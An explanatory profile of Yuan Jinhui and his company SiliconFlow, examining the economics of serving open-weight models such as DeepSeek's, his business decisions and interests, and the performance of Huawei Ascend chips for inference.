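# Yuan Jinhui on DeepSeek, open models and the cost of running AI

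## Who Yuan Jinhui is and what SiliconFlow sells

Yuan Jinhui (袁进辉) is a Chinese computer scientist and the founder and chief executive of SiliconFlow, a Beijing company that sells access to other developers' artificial intelligence models. SiliconFlow rents computing power to run models that developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released for anyone to use, and does not make its own models or chips. Customers pay by the token, a fragment of a word that serves as the unit in which a language model processes and produces text.

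Since 2024 Yuan has commented publicly on questions he faces as a supplier, and he has a financial interest in most of the answers. The questions include whether DeepSeek, the Hangzhou laboratory whose models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, can serve those models as cheaply as it says, whether Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's, and whether a company can make money by serving a model that its competitors can also download for free.

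### From training models to running them

Yuan received his doctorate in computer science from Tsinghua University in 2008 under Zhang Bo, a founding figure of Chinese AI research, and later became a lead researcher at Microsoft Research Asia. He left in 2016 to start a business, according to the technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi), in *刚刚，中国最大独立Token工厂又融资，年内已融29亿* (2026). At Microsoft he worked on LightLDA, a system for training very large topic models, which sort documents by subject, on a modest cluster of machines. The hard part was splitting a model too big for one machine across several without leaving the machines waiting for one another, and he has worked on versions of that problem ever since.

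Yuan's first company, OneFlow, dates from 2017, according to Hu's profile *SiliconFlow does AI integration*, on the business news site Bamboo Works. OneFlow built a training framework, the software researchers use to write and train neural networks. It gave the framework away, as Google and Facebook were already doing with theirs. The company went years without revenue, and Yuan later drew a lesson about open source from the experience, which influenced his dealings with DeepSeek's founder.

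In 2023 he sold OneFlow to a start-up that Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, had set up to build large language models. Wang stepped back for health reasons within months, and Meituan took over the start-up, including OneFlow. (Hu shortens this to a purchase by Meituan.) Yuan and several colleagues then left and founded SiliconFlow on 29 August 2023, turning from training models to running them. Yuan put up the entire initial capital of RMB1 million, according to *History, Development and Corporate Structure*, a chapter of the company's 30 June 2026 application for a Hong Kong listing.

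### How rented chips become tokens

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. A developer pays for training before the model earns anything, while inference costs money with every request. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, so SiliconFlow can serve DeepSeek's models without having paid to train them. Other companies in the business, known as model-as-a-service (MaaS), can do the same.

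Computing, mainly the rental of chips, made up 86.9% of SiliconFlow's cost of revenue in 2025, according to its listing application. Most of its suppliers are cloud companies and other owners of computing capacity. Under a separate arrangement, regional computing centres provide machines in return for a share of the revenue from the tokens those machines produce.

SiliconFlow runs its inference engine on the rented chips. This software loads a model's parameters, schedules customers' requests and generates the answers. Each request has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which relies mostly on a chip's arithmetic capacity. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, which relies mostly on the chip's memory. An engine can therefore work more efficiently by running the two phases on separate chips. It also stores the intermediate results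 for text already processed (the "KV cache"), so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token.

Much of the work is making this run on different hardware. Each chip family has its own software, and some lack operations that a given model needs. SiliconFlow supports Nvidia and AMD chips and Chinese ones including Huawei's Ascend family, MetaX and Moore Threads. It says it needs about three months to adapt its engine to a new domestic chip. Hu sees an opening for a neutral middleman because Chinese customers often own a mix of chips, but expects it to narrow if model developers, cloud companies and chipmakers integrate their products directly.

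SiliconFlow's platform grew from handling 47.8 billion tokens a day in December 2024 to 578.5 billion a day in April 2026, counting both user input and model output. The company was still small beside the cloud companies. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan put its share of China's token supply at 1.5% in 2025, fourth in the country. Hu noted that it did not make the research firm IDC's top five by revenue.

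### The three products

SiliconFlow sells the same underlying service in three forms. The figures below come from the listing application; in mid-2026 a dollar bought about RMB6.8.

| Product | What the customer gets | Usual way of paying | Paying customers, 2025 | Revenue, 2024 | Revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-per-token access ("serverless") | Use of models on chips shared with other customers | Prepaid credit, drawn down by the token | 716,012 | RMB0.5 million | RMB14.3 million |
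| Reserved capacity ("dedicated instances") | Chips set aside for one customer | Fixed fee for a period, or by the token | 49 | RMB0.6 million | RMB15.0 million |
| Installed software ("on-premise") | SiliconFlow's engine on the customer's own machines | Licence, installation and maintenance fees | 20 | RMB6.3 million | RMB26.1 million |

Pay-per-token access attracts many customers but brings in little money, about RMB20 per paying customer in 2025. SiliconFlow also has limited freedom in pricing. It sets prices based on the market and what the models' developers charge, sometimes at a discount, and bills input and output tokens separately.

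Customers who grow may move to reserved capacity. The application gives as one example an AI coding company that was using on the order of a hundred billion tokens a day and competing with other customers for shared chips at busy hours. SiliconFlow says the company cut its costs by more than half after moving to reserved chips, helped by a cache that could reuse earlier work for over 90% of its input. SiliconFlow sells installed software to large organisations that want to keep their data in-house, such as a state-owned power company with a mix of chips.

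The products differ commercially in who pays for idle chips. Customers who install the software on their own chips bear that cost, as do those who reserve capacity for a fixed fee. With pay-per-token access, SiliconFlow bears it, because it owes rent whether or not anyone sends a request. The company has so far run at a loss. Its exposure to idle costs is greatest with the kind of model that made DeepSeek famous.

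### Why a mixture-of-experts model needs a crowd

A conventional model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have 671 billion parameters but use about 37 billion on each token. In each layer that has experts, the router picks 8 of the 256 experts.

This reduces arithmetic but not memory use. The router's choice changes from token to token, so all 256 experts have to stay loaded. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight of Nvidia's H800 chips, the version made for China under US export rules. Serving even one user therefore requires two such servers, with 248 of the 256 experts in a layer idle at every step.

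Adding a few more users hardly helps. Before an expert can run, the chip has to fetch that expert's parameters from memory, which takes as long for one token as for two hundred. On paper, an H800 can perform about 590 eight-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Each one-byte parameter needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so an expert must receive roughly 300 tokens at once before the calculation takes as long as the fetch. With fewer, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory.

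During decode, each request supplies one token per step. If *B* requests are in progress, an expert receives on average *B* × 8/256 tokens, or *B*/32. To give every expert 300 tokens, a provider needs about 9,600 requests in progress at once. Two servers can't hold that many, because each request also needs memory for its KV cache.

Large-scale expert parallelism is the way round this. The provider spreads one copy of the experts over many chips and sends each token to whichever chips hold the experts it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip can hold 64 requests:

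| Arrangement | Requests in progress | Tokens per expert at each step | Experts each chip fetches per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 16 chips | 1,024 | 32 | 16 |
| Eight separate groups of 16 chips | 8,192 | 32 | 16 |
| One pool of 128 chips | 8,192 | 256 | 2 |
| The same pool at a quiet hour | 256 | 8 | 2 |

The second and third rows have the same number of chips and users. Each expert receives 32 tokens at a time when the chips run eight separate copies of the model, and 256 when they are pooled to run one copy. Pooling also means each chip fetches an eighth as much expert data to produce the same output. Removing the other seven copies frees memory for more requests, so the real gain can be larger than the table shows.

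With pooling, tokens have to travel between chips and back at every expert layer, which requires a fast network and software that hides the delay. Some experts receive more tokens than others, and the busiest one holds up the rest unless the provider keeps extra copies of it. The danger for a small provider is low demand, shown in the last row of the table. When requests fall to 256, each expert gets 8 tokens, but the provider still pays rent on 128 chips.

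The cost of a token depends on how many other people are using the same model at the same time. That favours a developer with a popular app and one or two models to serve. SiliconFlow has offered more than 170 models in total, and requests for one model don't help fill the experts of another. Cost also depends on when customers use the models. One customer, a maker of talking toys, has peaks in the school holidays and very little traffic at night. Nearly everything Yuan has said about the economics of serving DeepSeek's models involves utilization, the share of rented capacity that does paid work.

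### Yuan's statements and his interests

Yuan has given his longer accounts in interviews with the Chinese business press: the financial news group Caixin, the magazine *China Entrepreneur*, and Waves and Intelligent Emergence, which are both part of the technology publisher 36Kr. He also posts on social media and contributes a few sentences to his company's funding announcements. Most of this is in Chinese, so English readers depend on translated extracts. In parts of the interviews he recalls private conversations, which outsiders can seldom check. In his posts he responds briefly to the news of the day, so their dates matter.

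Yuan's funding statements are the weakest evidence. When SiliconFlow raised money early in 2025, he promised developers good value and reliable products, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Infrastructure Startup SiliconFlow Bags USD13.8 Million in Pre-A Fundraiser*. That June, when Alibaba Cloud led the next round, he said the business had "grown explosively" with the rise of open models and the demand for inference, and the first model he named was Alibaba's own Qwen, according to Yicai Global's *AliCloud Leads Fundraiser for Chinese AI Infrastructure Builder SiliconFlow*. Later accounts confirm the growth, but he had little reason to mention its cost in a funding announcement.

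In June 2026 SiliconFlow announced that it had completed a Series B of more than RMB2 billion, 智东西 reported. But its listing application from the same month lists RMB520 million for Series B and RMB740 million for a round called B+, a total of RMB1.26 billion. Money that arrived later may explain the gap, since SiliconFlow announced a second part of the B+ round in September.

At the time of the application, Yuan held 14.35% of the shares, worth about RMB1.1 billion at the RMB7.74 billion valuation investors had accepted that month. Four staff partnerships held another 30.13%. He has almost no economic interest in them, but SiliconFlow classes them as his close associates, and their votes and his together give him a bloc of about 44.5%. He is also chairman, chief executive and financial controller. Between early 2025 and June 2026, he sold shares for about RMB38.5 million in three transactions.

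Several of the other shareholders have a business interest in the questions he comments on. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and competes with SiliconFlow in selling tokens, held 7.42% and has a representative on the board. Huawei, which makes the Ascend chips, held 4.07% through its investment arm, Hubble. Wang Huiwen, who bought OneFlow, held 2.06%, and Meituan held 1.05%. The chipmakers Biren and Intellifusion had smaller holdings. The funding SiliconFlow announced in September 2026 will have diluted these percentages somewhat. DeepSeek is not among the named shareholders, so when Yuan praises its models, he is praising a company that supplies them to SiliconFlow for free and also competes with it to sell the same tokens to the same customers.

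## Two offers from DeepSeek's founder that Yuan turned down

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded. By Yuan's account, Liang made him two offers. In 2023 Liang was willing to invest in SiliconFlow but wanted it to open-source its inference engine, so that anyone could read, use and change the code. In December 2024 he suggested that Yuan rent a large cluster of Nvidia servers to run DeepSeek's new model, V3. Yuan declined both offers, and by the end of January 2025 he had said publicly that he regretted declining the second.

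### An investment with a condition

SiliconFlow needed investors in 2023. It had revenue of about RMB6,000 that year and spent RMB10.8 million on research and development, according to the full text of its listing application (*申請版本*). It began raising its first round only in December.

Liang probably wanted the engine opened for reasons similar to those he gave for open source the following year, in a July 2024 interview with Waves. He argued that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead when technology is changing quickly. He thought the lasting advantage was a team that keeps learning, and that publishing its work helps attract good engineers. He also wanted DeepSeek to concentrate on models and research while other companies built businesses on them.

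An open engine could have helped SiliconFlow in similar ways. Outside programmers and chipmakers might have added support for new hardware, work that SiliconFlow otherwise has to do itself. An open engine would also have helped DeepSeek, because any cloud company could have used it to serve DeepSeek's models.

Yuan's experience at OneFlow had been less encouraging. Its free training framework had far fewer users than Google's TensorFlow or Facebook's PyTorch, and he concluded that open-sourcing a product is not enough to make it succeed. SiliconFlow also had little of its own to sell apart from its engine.

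The two men had different commercial interests in whether the software for running models should be free. Free software helps a model developer because more companies can then offer its models, while a company that sells the software benefits from charging for it and having free models to run.

Later events partly support each of them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released vLLM, an open-source inference engine, in June 2023. It became one of the most widely used, which shows that an open engine could attract many users even though OneFlow had not. But SiliconFlow earned 85.4% of its 2024 revenue from installing its software on customers' own machines, and it would have struggled to charge those customers licence fees for an engine they could download.

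DeepSeek later faced a similar decision about its own engine. In April 2025 it said it could not maintain a public version because the engine was built on a heavily modified early copy of vLLM and closely tied to its internal systems. It chose to release separate components and contribute improvements to existing open-source projects. Neither company released its whole engine, though DeepSeek's reasons were practical and Yuan's were largely commercial.

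### Free models and a proprietary engine

Yuan's refusal left SiliconFlow relying on other developers to open-source their models, while it keeps its own main engine proprietary and tries to stay neutral between models.

SiliconFlow has open-sourced some of its software. OneDiff speeds up diffusion models, which generate images. BizyAir is an add-on for ComfyUI, a popular program for building image-generation workflows, and lets users without a powerful chip run the work on SiliconFlow's cloud. Neither gives competitors the engine SiliconFlow uses for large language models, and BizyAir can bring customers to the company's cloud service.

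SiliconFlow acknowledges in its listing application that this position depends on other companies' choices. Most of the tokens it sells come from open models. Their developers could stop releasing the weights or start charging for them, particularly when a model is ahead of its rivals. Open models could also remain free but fall behind closed ones, and customers might then not want the tokens. Listing applications have to set out such risks whether or not they are likely, but there are precedents for developers withholding weights. Alibaba has released many Qwen models but kept others, including its large Max models, as paid services.

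A developer can also hurt SiliconFlow without closing its models. Hu notes that DeepSeek reportedly raised more than RMB50 billion in its first outside funding round, and that cash-rich developers could build the services that middlemen now sell.

SiliconFlow answers that customers want a choice of models. One developer's model may lead for a few months before another overtakes it, and a supplier that offers both can keep the customer. Some customers also use several models for one job. *对话PPIO姚欣* (王, 2026) reported that PPIO, a competitor, launched a service in July 2026 that sends simple questions to small models and harder ones to stronger models. The service can also send a difficult question to several models and combine their answers. A company that sold only its own model would struggle to offer this.

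Alibaba, Zhipu and SenseTime all own stakes in SiliconFlow and sell access to models themselves, which complicates SiliconFlow's claim to neutrality. DoNews' *硅基流动冲刺港股* (2026) raised the possibility that their interests could influence SiliconFlow's long-term decisions. SiliconFlow replied that it runs its business independently and that its investors' businesses complement its own. SiliconFlow accepted these companies as shareholders, which suggests that Yuan had objected more to Liang's condition than to taking money from a model developer.

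SiliconFlow has a similar difficulty staying neutral between chips. In 2025, one corporate group was its second-largest customer through one subsidiary and its fifth-largest supplier through another. The group paid SiliconFlow RMB7.1 million, mainly to adapt models to the group's chips, and sold it RMB12.6 million of computing power. DoNews points out that SiliconFlow therefore depends on the group as both a customer and a supplier. This arrangement and the shareholdings give SiliconFlow reasons to keep certain chipmakers and model developers happy, though they don't prove that it has favoured anyone.

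### The advice to rent 80 servers

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. Liang suggested that SiliconFlow deploy it on at least 20 servers with H800 chips, and ideally 80, which meant 160 to 640 chips.

The numbers made technical sense because a mixture-of-experts model is cheap to serve only when it keeps many chips busy. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek described a minimum arrangement of 4 servers to process prompts and 40 to generate answers. Two months later it described a smaller version with 4 servers for prompts and 18 for answers, or 22 in all, which is close to Liang's minimum of 20.

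Yuan put the cost at RMB5 million to RMB6 million a month. An H800 server rented for about RMB70,000 to RMB80,000 a month, so 80 of them would have cost RMB5.6 million to RMB6.4 million, roughly his figure. One month's rent would have equalled about three quarters of SiliconFlow's 2024 revenue.

The table compares Liang's minimum with his preferred number. The last row assumes that SiliconFlow could charge RMB2 per million tokens, the price DeepSeek charged for V3's output at launch. DeepSeek charged less for input, so the real requirement would have been higher.

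| | 20 servers | 80 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | RMB1.4–1.6 million | RMB5.6–6.4 million |
| One month's rent as a share of 2024 revenue | 19–22% | 76–87% |
| Rent for a full year | RMB17–19 million | RMB67–77 million |
| Paid tokens needed each day to cover the rent | 23–27 billion | 93–107 billion |

In December 2024 SiliconFlow was handling 47.8 billion tokens a day across all its models, many of them free to use. To cover the rent on 80 servers, it would have needed about twice that volume in paid V3 traffic alone. To cover 20 servers, it would have needed about half that daily volume in paid V3 traffic.

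SiliconFlow could have paid for the servers for a while. It ended 2024 with RMB57.6 million in current assets, mostly cash, after its operations used RMB46.5 million that year. At that rate, those assets would have lasted about 15 months. Renting 20 servers without earning anything from them would have cut this to about 11 months, and renting 80 to about six. New investment could have extended these periods, and SiliconFlow announced a funding round early in 2025.

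### The January post and what Yuan knew in December

Demand changed within a month, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as V3, on 20 January 2025. A week later its app topped Apple's US download chart, and DeepSeek was struggling to serve everyone who wanted to use it. A company with a cluster already running V3 could have switched it to R1 and served some of the users DeepSeek couldn't.

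On 28 January, the eve of the Chinese New Year, Yuan posted on social media that he regretted not following Liang's advice. SiliconFlow then found another way to offer the models, using Huawei chips, and launched that service in early February.

Given what Yuan knew in December, refusing to rent 80 servers was reasonable, though his regret is understandable. V3 had impressed engineers, but few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek. SiliconFlow's pay-per-token business had brought in only RMB455,000 in 2024. The company also lacked the software to run V3 the way DeepSeek did. DeepSeek had described its method but did not release its library for sending tokens between experts on different chips until late February. SiliconFlow would have had to write its own while paying rent on the servers.

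The case against renting 20 is weaker. They would have cost about RMB1.5 million a month, which SiliconFlow could have afforded for a short trial. Its engineers would have learned how to serve V3 at scale, and the company would have had working capacity when demand arrived. Yuan also knew that a stronger reasoning model might be coming, because DeepSeek had released a preview of one in November. Liang knew much more about how close R1 was, so Yuan had reason to take his advice seriously.

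Still, the larger cluster might have been a bad investment even if the launch had succeeded. SiliconFlow would have gained users in February but still owed rent after the rush ended. It could have earned that rent back only if enough users had stayed and bought enough tokens.

### A swimming pool and a river

Yuan expected demand for inference to grow for a long time and to rise about tenfold. He compared the data used in training to a swimming pool and the data processed in inference to an endless river. Training uses a large but limited body of text, while people keep sending new requests for as long as they use the model.

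These remarks are hard to date because Waves published them on a page dated October 2025 but may have reused an interview from 2024. If Yuan made them in 2024, he was predicting a boom that soon followed. By October 2025 the boom was well under way, so he would mostly have been describing it.

The comparison has a weakness in either case. Developers now train reasoning models such as R1 partly by having them generate many attempts at a problem and rewarding the successful ones. This training uses a lot of inference and creates new data, so the pool has its own supply of water. That strengthens Yuan's point about the need for inference, but much of the work happens in the developers' own data centres, where SiliconFlow earns nothing from it.

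He was right about the size of the increase. Hu reports that the research firm IDC counted 114 trillion tokens of business use of hosted models in China in 2024 and 1.94 quadrillion in 2025, a seventeenfold rise. Frost & Sullivan's estimate of China's growth, 1,602.6%, is nearly identical, so the two firms may be drawing on common data.

In February 2025 Yuan also forecast that applications built on open models would multiply. This is harder to test, because a token count measures how much people use models, not how many applications they build, and doesn't separate open models from closed ones. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, had 49.2% of China's public-cloud market in the first half of 2025, according to IDC figures in DoNews. Alibaba had 27% and Baidu 17%, which left about 7% for everyone else. Volcano Engine mainly promotes ByteDance's own Doubao models, most of which are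 closed. Open models may well have encouraged companies to build applications, but much of the growth went to large companies with models of their own.

Revenue was also small for such a large volume. IDC put China's 2025 public-cloud revenue from these services at RMB3.07 billion. If that figure covers roughly the same use as IDC's token count, suppliers earned about RMB1.6 per million tokens.

### The users who left and the tokens that stayed

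SiliconFlow's users show why a surge in interest is a poor guide to lasting demand. Many people came to its platform in February 2025 because DeepSeek's app kept failing to respond. In the middle of that month, Tencent added R1 to its free chatbot, Yuanbao. Casual users could then get the same model in a finished app and no longer needed an account with SiliconFlow, a supplier aimed at programmers.

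About 5.45 million people used SiliconFlow's pay-per-token service in 2025, and 1.45 million used it in the first four months of 2026. This comparison exaggerates the fall because the second period is shorter. The number of users who bought credit fell much less, from 716,012 to 642,866, so their share of active users rose from 13% to 44%.

Token volumes kept rising after the casual users left:

| Month | Average tokens a day on SiliconFlow's cloud | Change since previous row |
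|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 47.8 billion | |
| December 2025 | 163.1 billion | 3.4 times |
| April 2026 | 578.5 billion | 3.5 times |

The platform grew by about as much in the first four months of 2026 as in all of 2025. In April it handled an average of about 400,000 tokens a day per active user, as much text as several long novels. A few very large customers account for part of this. For example, the AI coding company that moved to reserved chips needs about twice as many tokens a day as the whole platform handled in December 2024.

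Coding tools use so many tokens because they often work as agents, programs that call a model at each of the many steps in a task. An agent may read files, change one, run a test, and send the result back to the model along with everything it has done so far. Most of the tokens are input that the model processes repeatedly, and no person needs to read them.

By mid-2026 agents had become a common explanation for the growth in token sales. The headline of 财新网's (Caixin's) *硅基流动完成超20亿元B轮融资 智能体催热MaaS赛道* (2026) credits them with heating up the market. Yao Xin, PPIO's chief executive, told 王 that agents were replacing people as the main customers for tokens. The same article cites an estimate by the consultancy CIC that an agent's task now takes tens or even hundreds of thousands of tokens, up from hundreds in earlier systems. Inference costs have been falling more than tenfold a year, but on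 these figures tokens per task have risen faster. Yao, like Yuan, has a commercial interest in predicting more demand, although SiliconFlow's traffic fits his explanation.

When SiliconFlow announced its funding in June 2026, it said it was handling several trillion tokens a day, according to 凤凰网科技's (Phoenix Technology's) *"Token工厂"硅基流动完成新一轮超20亿元融资* (2026). Its listing application from the same month gives a daily average of 578.5 billion for April and a single-day peak of 1.07 trillion. At the growth rate of the previous four months, the average would have reached about 1.1 trillion by the end of June. The larger figure may include tokens produced on customers' own machines, which the application leaves out of its cloud total. The lower figure is safer to use because the application defines what it covers.

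Forecasts for the whole market are much higher than Yuan's tenfold increase. IDC expects China to use 40,000 trillion tokens in 2026, about 20 times as many as in 2025. Frost & Sullivan, whose forecast SiliconFlow uses in its application, expects 53.2 quintillion in 2030. That would be about 100 million tokens a day for every person in China, which only software working largely on its own could use.

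## Running DeepSeek on Huawei chips

SiliconFlow had turned down the H800 cluster, so it had too few Nvidia chips when demand for DeepSeek's models arrived at the end of January 2025. It partnered with Huawei Cloud, which rents out computing power on Huawei's Ascend chips. The two companies worked through the Lunar New Year holiday and launched a service running V3 and R1 on those chips on 1 February.

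Huawei Cloud announced that the models performed as well on its service as on "global premium" graphics chips, according to Jiang in *Tech war*, a *South China Morning Post* report. Neither company specified which Ascend chips the service used, so outsiders had little way to check this. SiliconFlow charged RMB1 per million input tokens and RMB2 per million output tokens for V3, and RMB4 and RMB16 for R1. Its output price for V3 matched DeepSeek's own at launch, so it gives little idea of what the Ascend chips cost to run.

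SiliconFlow could move quickly because it had already worked on operators, communication and system optimization for Ascend. An operator is a small program that performs one step of a model's calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. Programmers have spent years refining operators for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, but for Ascend they have to write or tune operators for CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Communication work deals with the traffic between experts, and system optimization deals with how requests are scheduled.

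Traffic surged after the launch, and SiliconFlow limited how much free users could send. Its head start was short because Baidu's and Alibaba's cloud businesses both announced DeepSeek models on 3 February, according to Pandaily's *Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Other Platforms Launch DeepSeek*.

### What Yuan claims for Ascend

Yuan argues that Ascend chips are reliable and cost-effective for large-scale inference. He also says that developers who use a model through SiliconFlow can't tell which chip it runs on, and that adapting models to the chips is getting easier because the leading models have similar designs. He has an interest in these claims, since Huawei owns part of SiliconFlow.

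Developers send and receive text, so they would notice the chip only if the answers came more slowly, failed more often or got worse. DeepSeek's models use an eight-bit floating-point format, which can represent both very large and very small numbers. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, doesn't support that format, so engineers convert the model's parameters to eight-bit integers. These are evenly spaced, and a few extreme values can stretch the scale so far that ordinary values lose precision, which can make the answers worse.

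The claim about similar designs is partly right. Huawei's own Pangu Ultra MoE model has 718 billion parameters and picks 8 of 256 experts in each layer, much like DeepSeek's V3. An engineer who has made one run well on Ascend can reuse much of the work for the other. But designs have since diverged. Moonshot's Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 experts, and Meituan's LongCat 2.0 varies how many parameters it uses from token to token. Similarity between models also helps little when the chip is new. SiliconFlow still allows about three months for a new chip.

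### A test on 256 chips

The most detailed evidence comes from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, June 2025), which describes running R1 on a machine that links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks. Ten of the 46 authors worked at SiliconFlow and the rest at Huawei, so they were testing a system their own companies had built.

The researchers used 256 Ascend chips. Six groups of 16 processed prompts, and one group of 160 generated answers. Each chip contains two processors, so the group of 160 had 320 processors. The researchers put one expert on each, which is about as far as R1's design allows large-scale expert parallelism to go. The 320 experts included all 256 that the router chooses from, plus spare copies of busy ones and copies of the "shared" expert that every token uses.

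Huawei's machine moved tokens between experts faster than H800s running DeepSeek's software. With the experts spread over 256 processors, sending tokens to them took 152 microseconds, compared with 194 on the H800s. Collecting the results took 149 microseconds, compared with 360. The researchers also shrank the messages by converting tokens to eight-bit integers before sending them.

The table compares speeds per chip. The prompt figures exclude text whose results were already cached. SGLang is an open-source inference engine.

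| System | Chip | Prompt tokens per second | Output tokens per second | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and SiliconFlow, test | Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 | 49.4 ms |
| DeepSeek, live service | H800 | 4,026 | 1,850 | about 50 ms |
| DeepSeek, benchmark | H800 | 7,839 | 2,325 | about 50 ms |
| SGLang, test | H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 | about 56 ms |

The Ascend system beat DeepSeek's live service in both phases, but the comparison favors Ascend. A live service has to handle uneven traffic and requests of every length, while the researchers chose their test workload. Compared with DeepSeek's benchmark, which is a closer match, the Ascend chips ran at 72% of the H800's speed on prompts and 84% on output. Zuo and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's benchmark had nearly perfect balance between experts. They project that with the same balance, their own system would reach 6,688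 prompt tokens per second, or 85% of DeepSeek's figure.

R1 can draft an extra token at each step and check it at the next. In calculating the output speed, the researchers also assumed that 70% of these drafts would pass. SGLang's test used the same figure. The rate in real traffic could be higher or lower, depending on how predictable the text is.

The paper claims that the Ascend system is more efficient, measuring efficiency as each chip's speed divided by its peak arithmetic capacity. Ascend generates 1.29 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of capacity, against 1.17 for the H800 in DeepSeek's benchmark. But generating answers depends mostly on memory and hardly uses the chip's arithmetic capacity. The Ascend chip has about three quarters of the H800's arithmetic capacity, so dividing by that capacity makes it look more efficient. Cost per token would be a better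 test of Yuan's claim that Ascend is cost-effective. The paper evaluates speed and accuracy, but not the machine's price or how often it breaks down.

Generating answers faster for each user sharply reduced each chip's total output. At 49.4 milliseconds per token, or about 20 tokens a second for each user, a chip could handle 96 requests at once and produced 1,943 tokens a second. When the researchers cut the time to 14.9 milliseconds, or about 67 tokens a second for each user, a chip could handle only 8 requests at once and its output fell to 538 tokens a second. For prompts of about 4,000 tokens, users waited roughly 2.5 seconds for the first token, or about one second when the system could reuse 90% of the prompt from its cache.

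The accuracy results support Yuan's claim that developers can't tell the difference. The researchers compared their converted R1 with DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks. Their version scored higher on five and lower on 11, but never lower by more than 0.73 percentage points.

The paper shows that four months after the February service, the companies' engineers could run R1 on Ascend at close to the speed of Nvidia's export chip, with almost no loss of quality. Hu takes this as a sign that SiliconFlow was doing more than reselling access to a model. The paper can't show how good the February service was, because the companies never said what hardware it ran on.

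### Why the case is weaker for training

Nvidia's lead is largest in arithmetic, and training requires far more arithmetic than inference does. In training, the chips calculate how billions of parameters should change and keep those changes consistent across the cluster, so one slow or faulty machine can hold up thousands of others. For inference, a company can run several separate copies of a model, so a breakdown in one needn't stop the rest.

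For newer chips, Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that Nvidia's GB300 has about twice the memory capacity and bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and does about three times as much work in inference but eight to ten times as much in training. Cunningham also estimates that the two chips use about the same energy per token when serving a model, while the older 910C uses roughly three times as much. These figures come from a model of the hardware rather than direct tests, but they fit the pattern in the CloudMatrix384 results.

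Chinese companies can still train large models on domestic chips. Meituan said it trained LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham finds this technically plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days, probably on chips of the same class as Huawei's older 910B. Meituan hasn't disclosed how efficiently the cluster ran.

DeepSeek's use of Ascend for training is less clear. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it had used Ascend chips to train the model. "Training" can mean the long initial run or the later stages, which consist largely of inference and so suit Ascend better. Cunningham concludes that the evidence doesn't establish that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for V4's initial run.

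### DeepSeek's own traffic on Ascend

By the end of 2026 DeepSeek was serving its own users on Ascend chips, which is stronger evidence for Yuan's view than a test by his own engineers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released the code it uses for this on 1 December. DeepSeek said the system had handled large-scale traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

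It also published figures from the live service, reported in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). The average prompt was about 98,000 tokens, and the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds. Each user then received about 138 tokens a second. The wait was short because the system found 97.2% of the input in its cache, so it processed only about 2,800 new tokens for an average prompt. The model and the chip, the Ascend 950DT, are both newer than those in the CloudMatrix384 test, so the difference between the two sets of figures doesn't measure how much Ascend improved.

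DeepSeek had earlier held back its inference engine, but in October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the framework behind its services, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). Any cloud company can now start from DeepSeek's own code to run DeepSeek models on Ascend, which may hurt SiliconFlow's business. If adaptation is getting easier, as Yuan says, customers have less reason to pay SiliconFlow for it, unless they run a mix of models and chips.

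### Whether China has enough chips

Huawei said its Ascend systems could run V4 on the day of its release in April 2026. But Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned the same day that the model's capacity would stay limited until the second half of the year, when Huawei expected to ship its new Ascend 950PR machines in quantity.

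In February 2025, Yuan urged Chinese companies to strengthen their inference capabilities so that they could offer more powerful applications, according to Caixin's *Boost Inference to Follow in DeepSeek's Footsteps, AI Veteran Tells Chinese Firms* (2025). Caixin describes inference as how models generate responses. But Chinese uses the same word, 推理, for inference and reasoning, so Yuan may have meant that companies should build models that reason better. Either way, the advice is not evidence of his views on US export controls or China's chances of competing with the United States.

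In a transcript of an investor meeting that leaked in July 2026, Liang identifies computing power as what separates China from the United States. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. He also reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for inference and estimates that such a fleet could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's current traffic.

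The national shortage looks much larger. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI studied a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on its buildings, then estimated how much power the units could support and how many chips Huawei could have installed. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the combined capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

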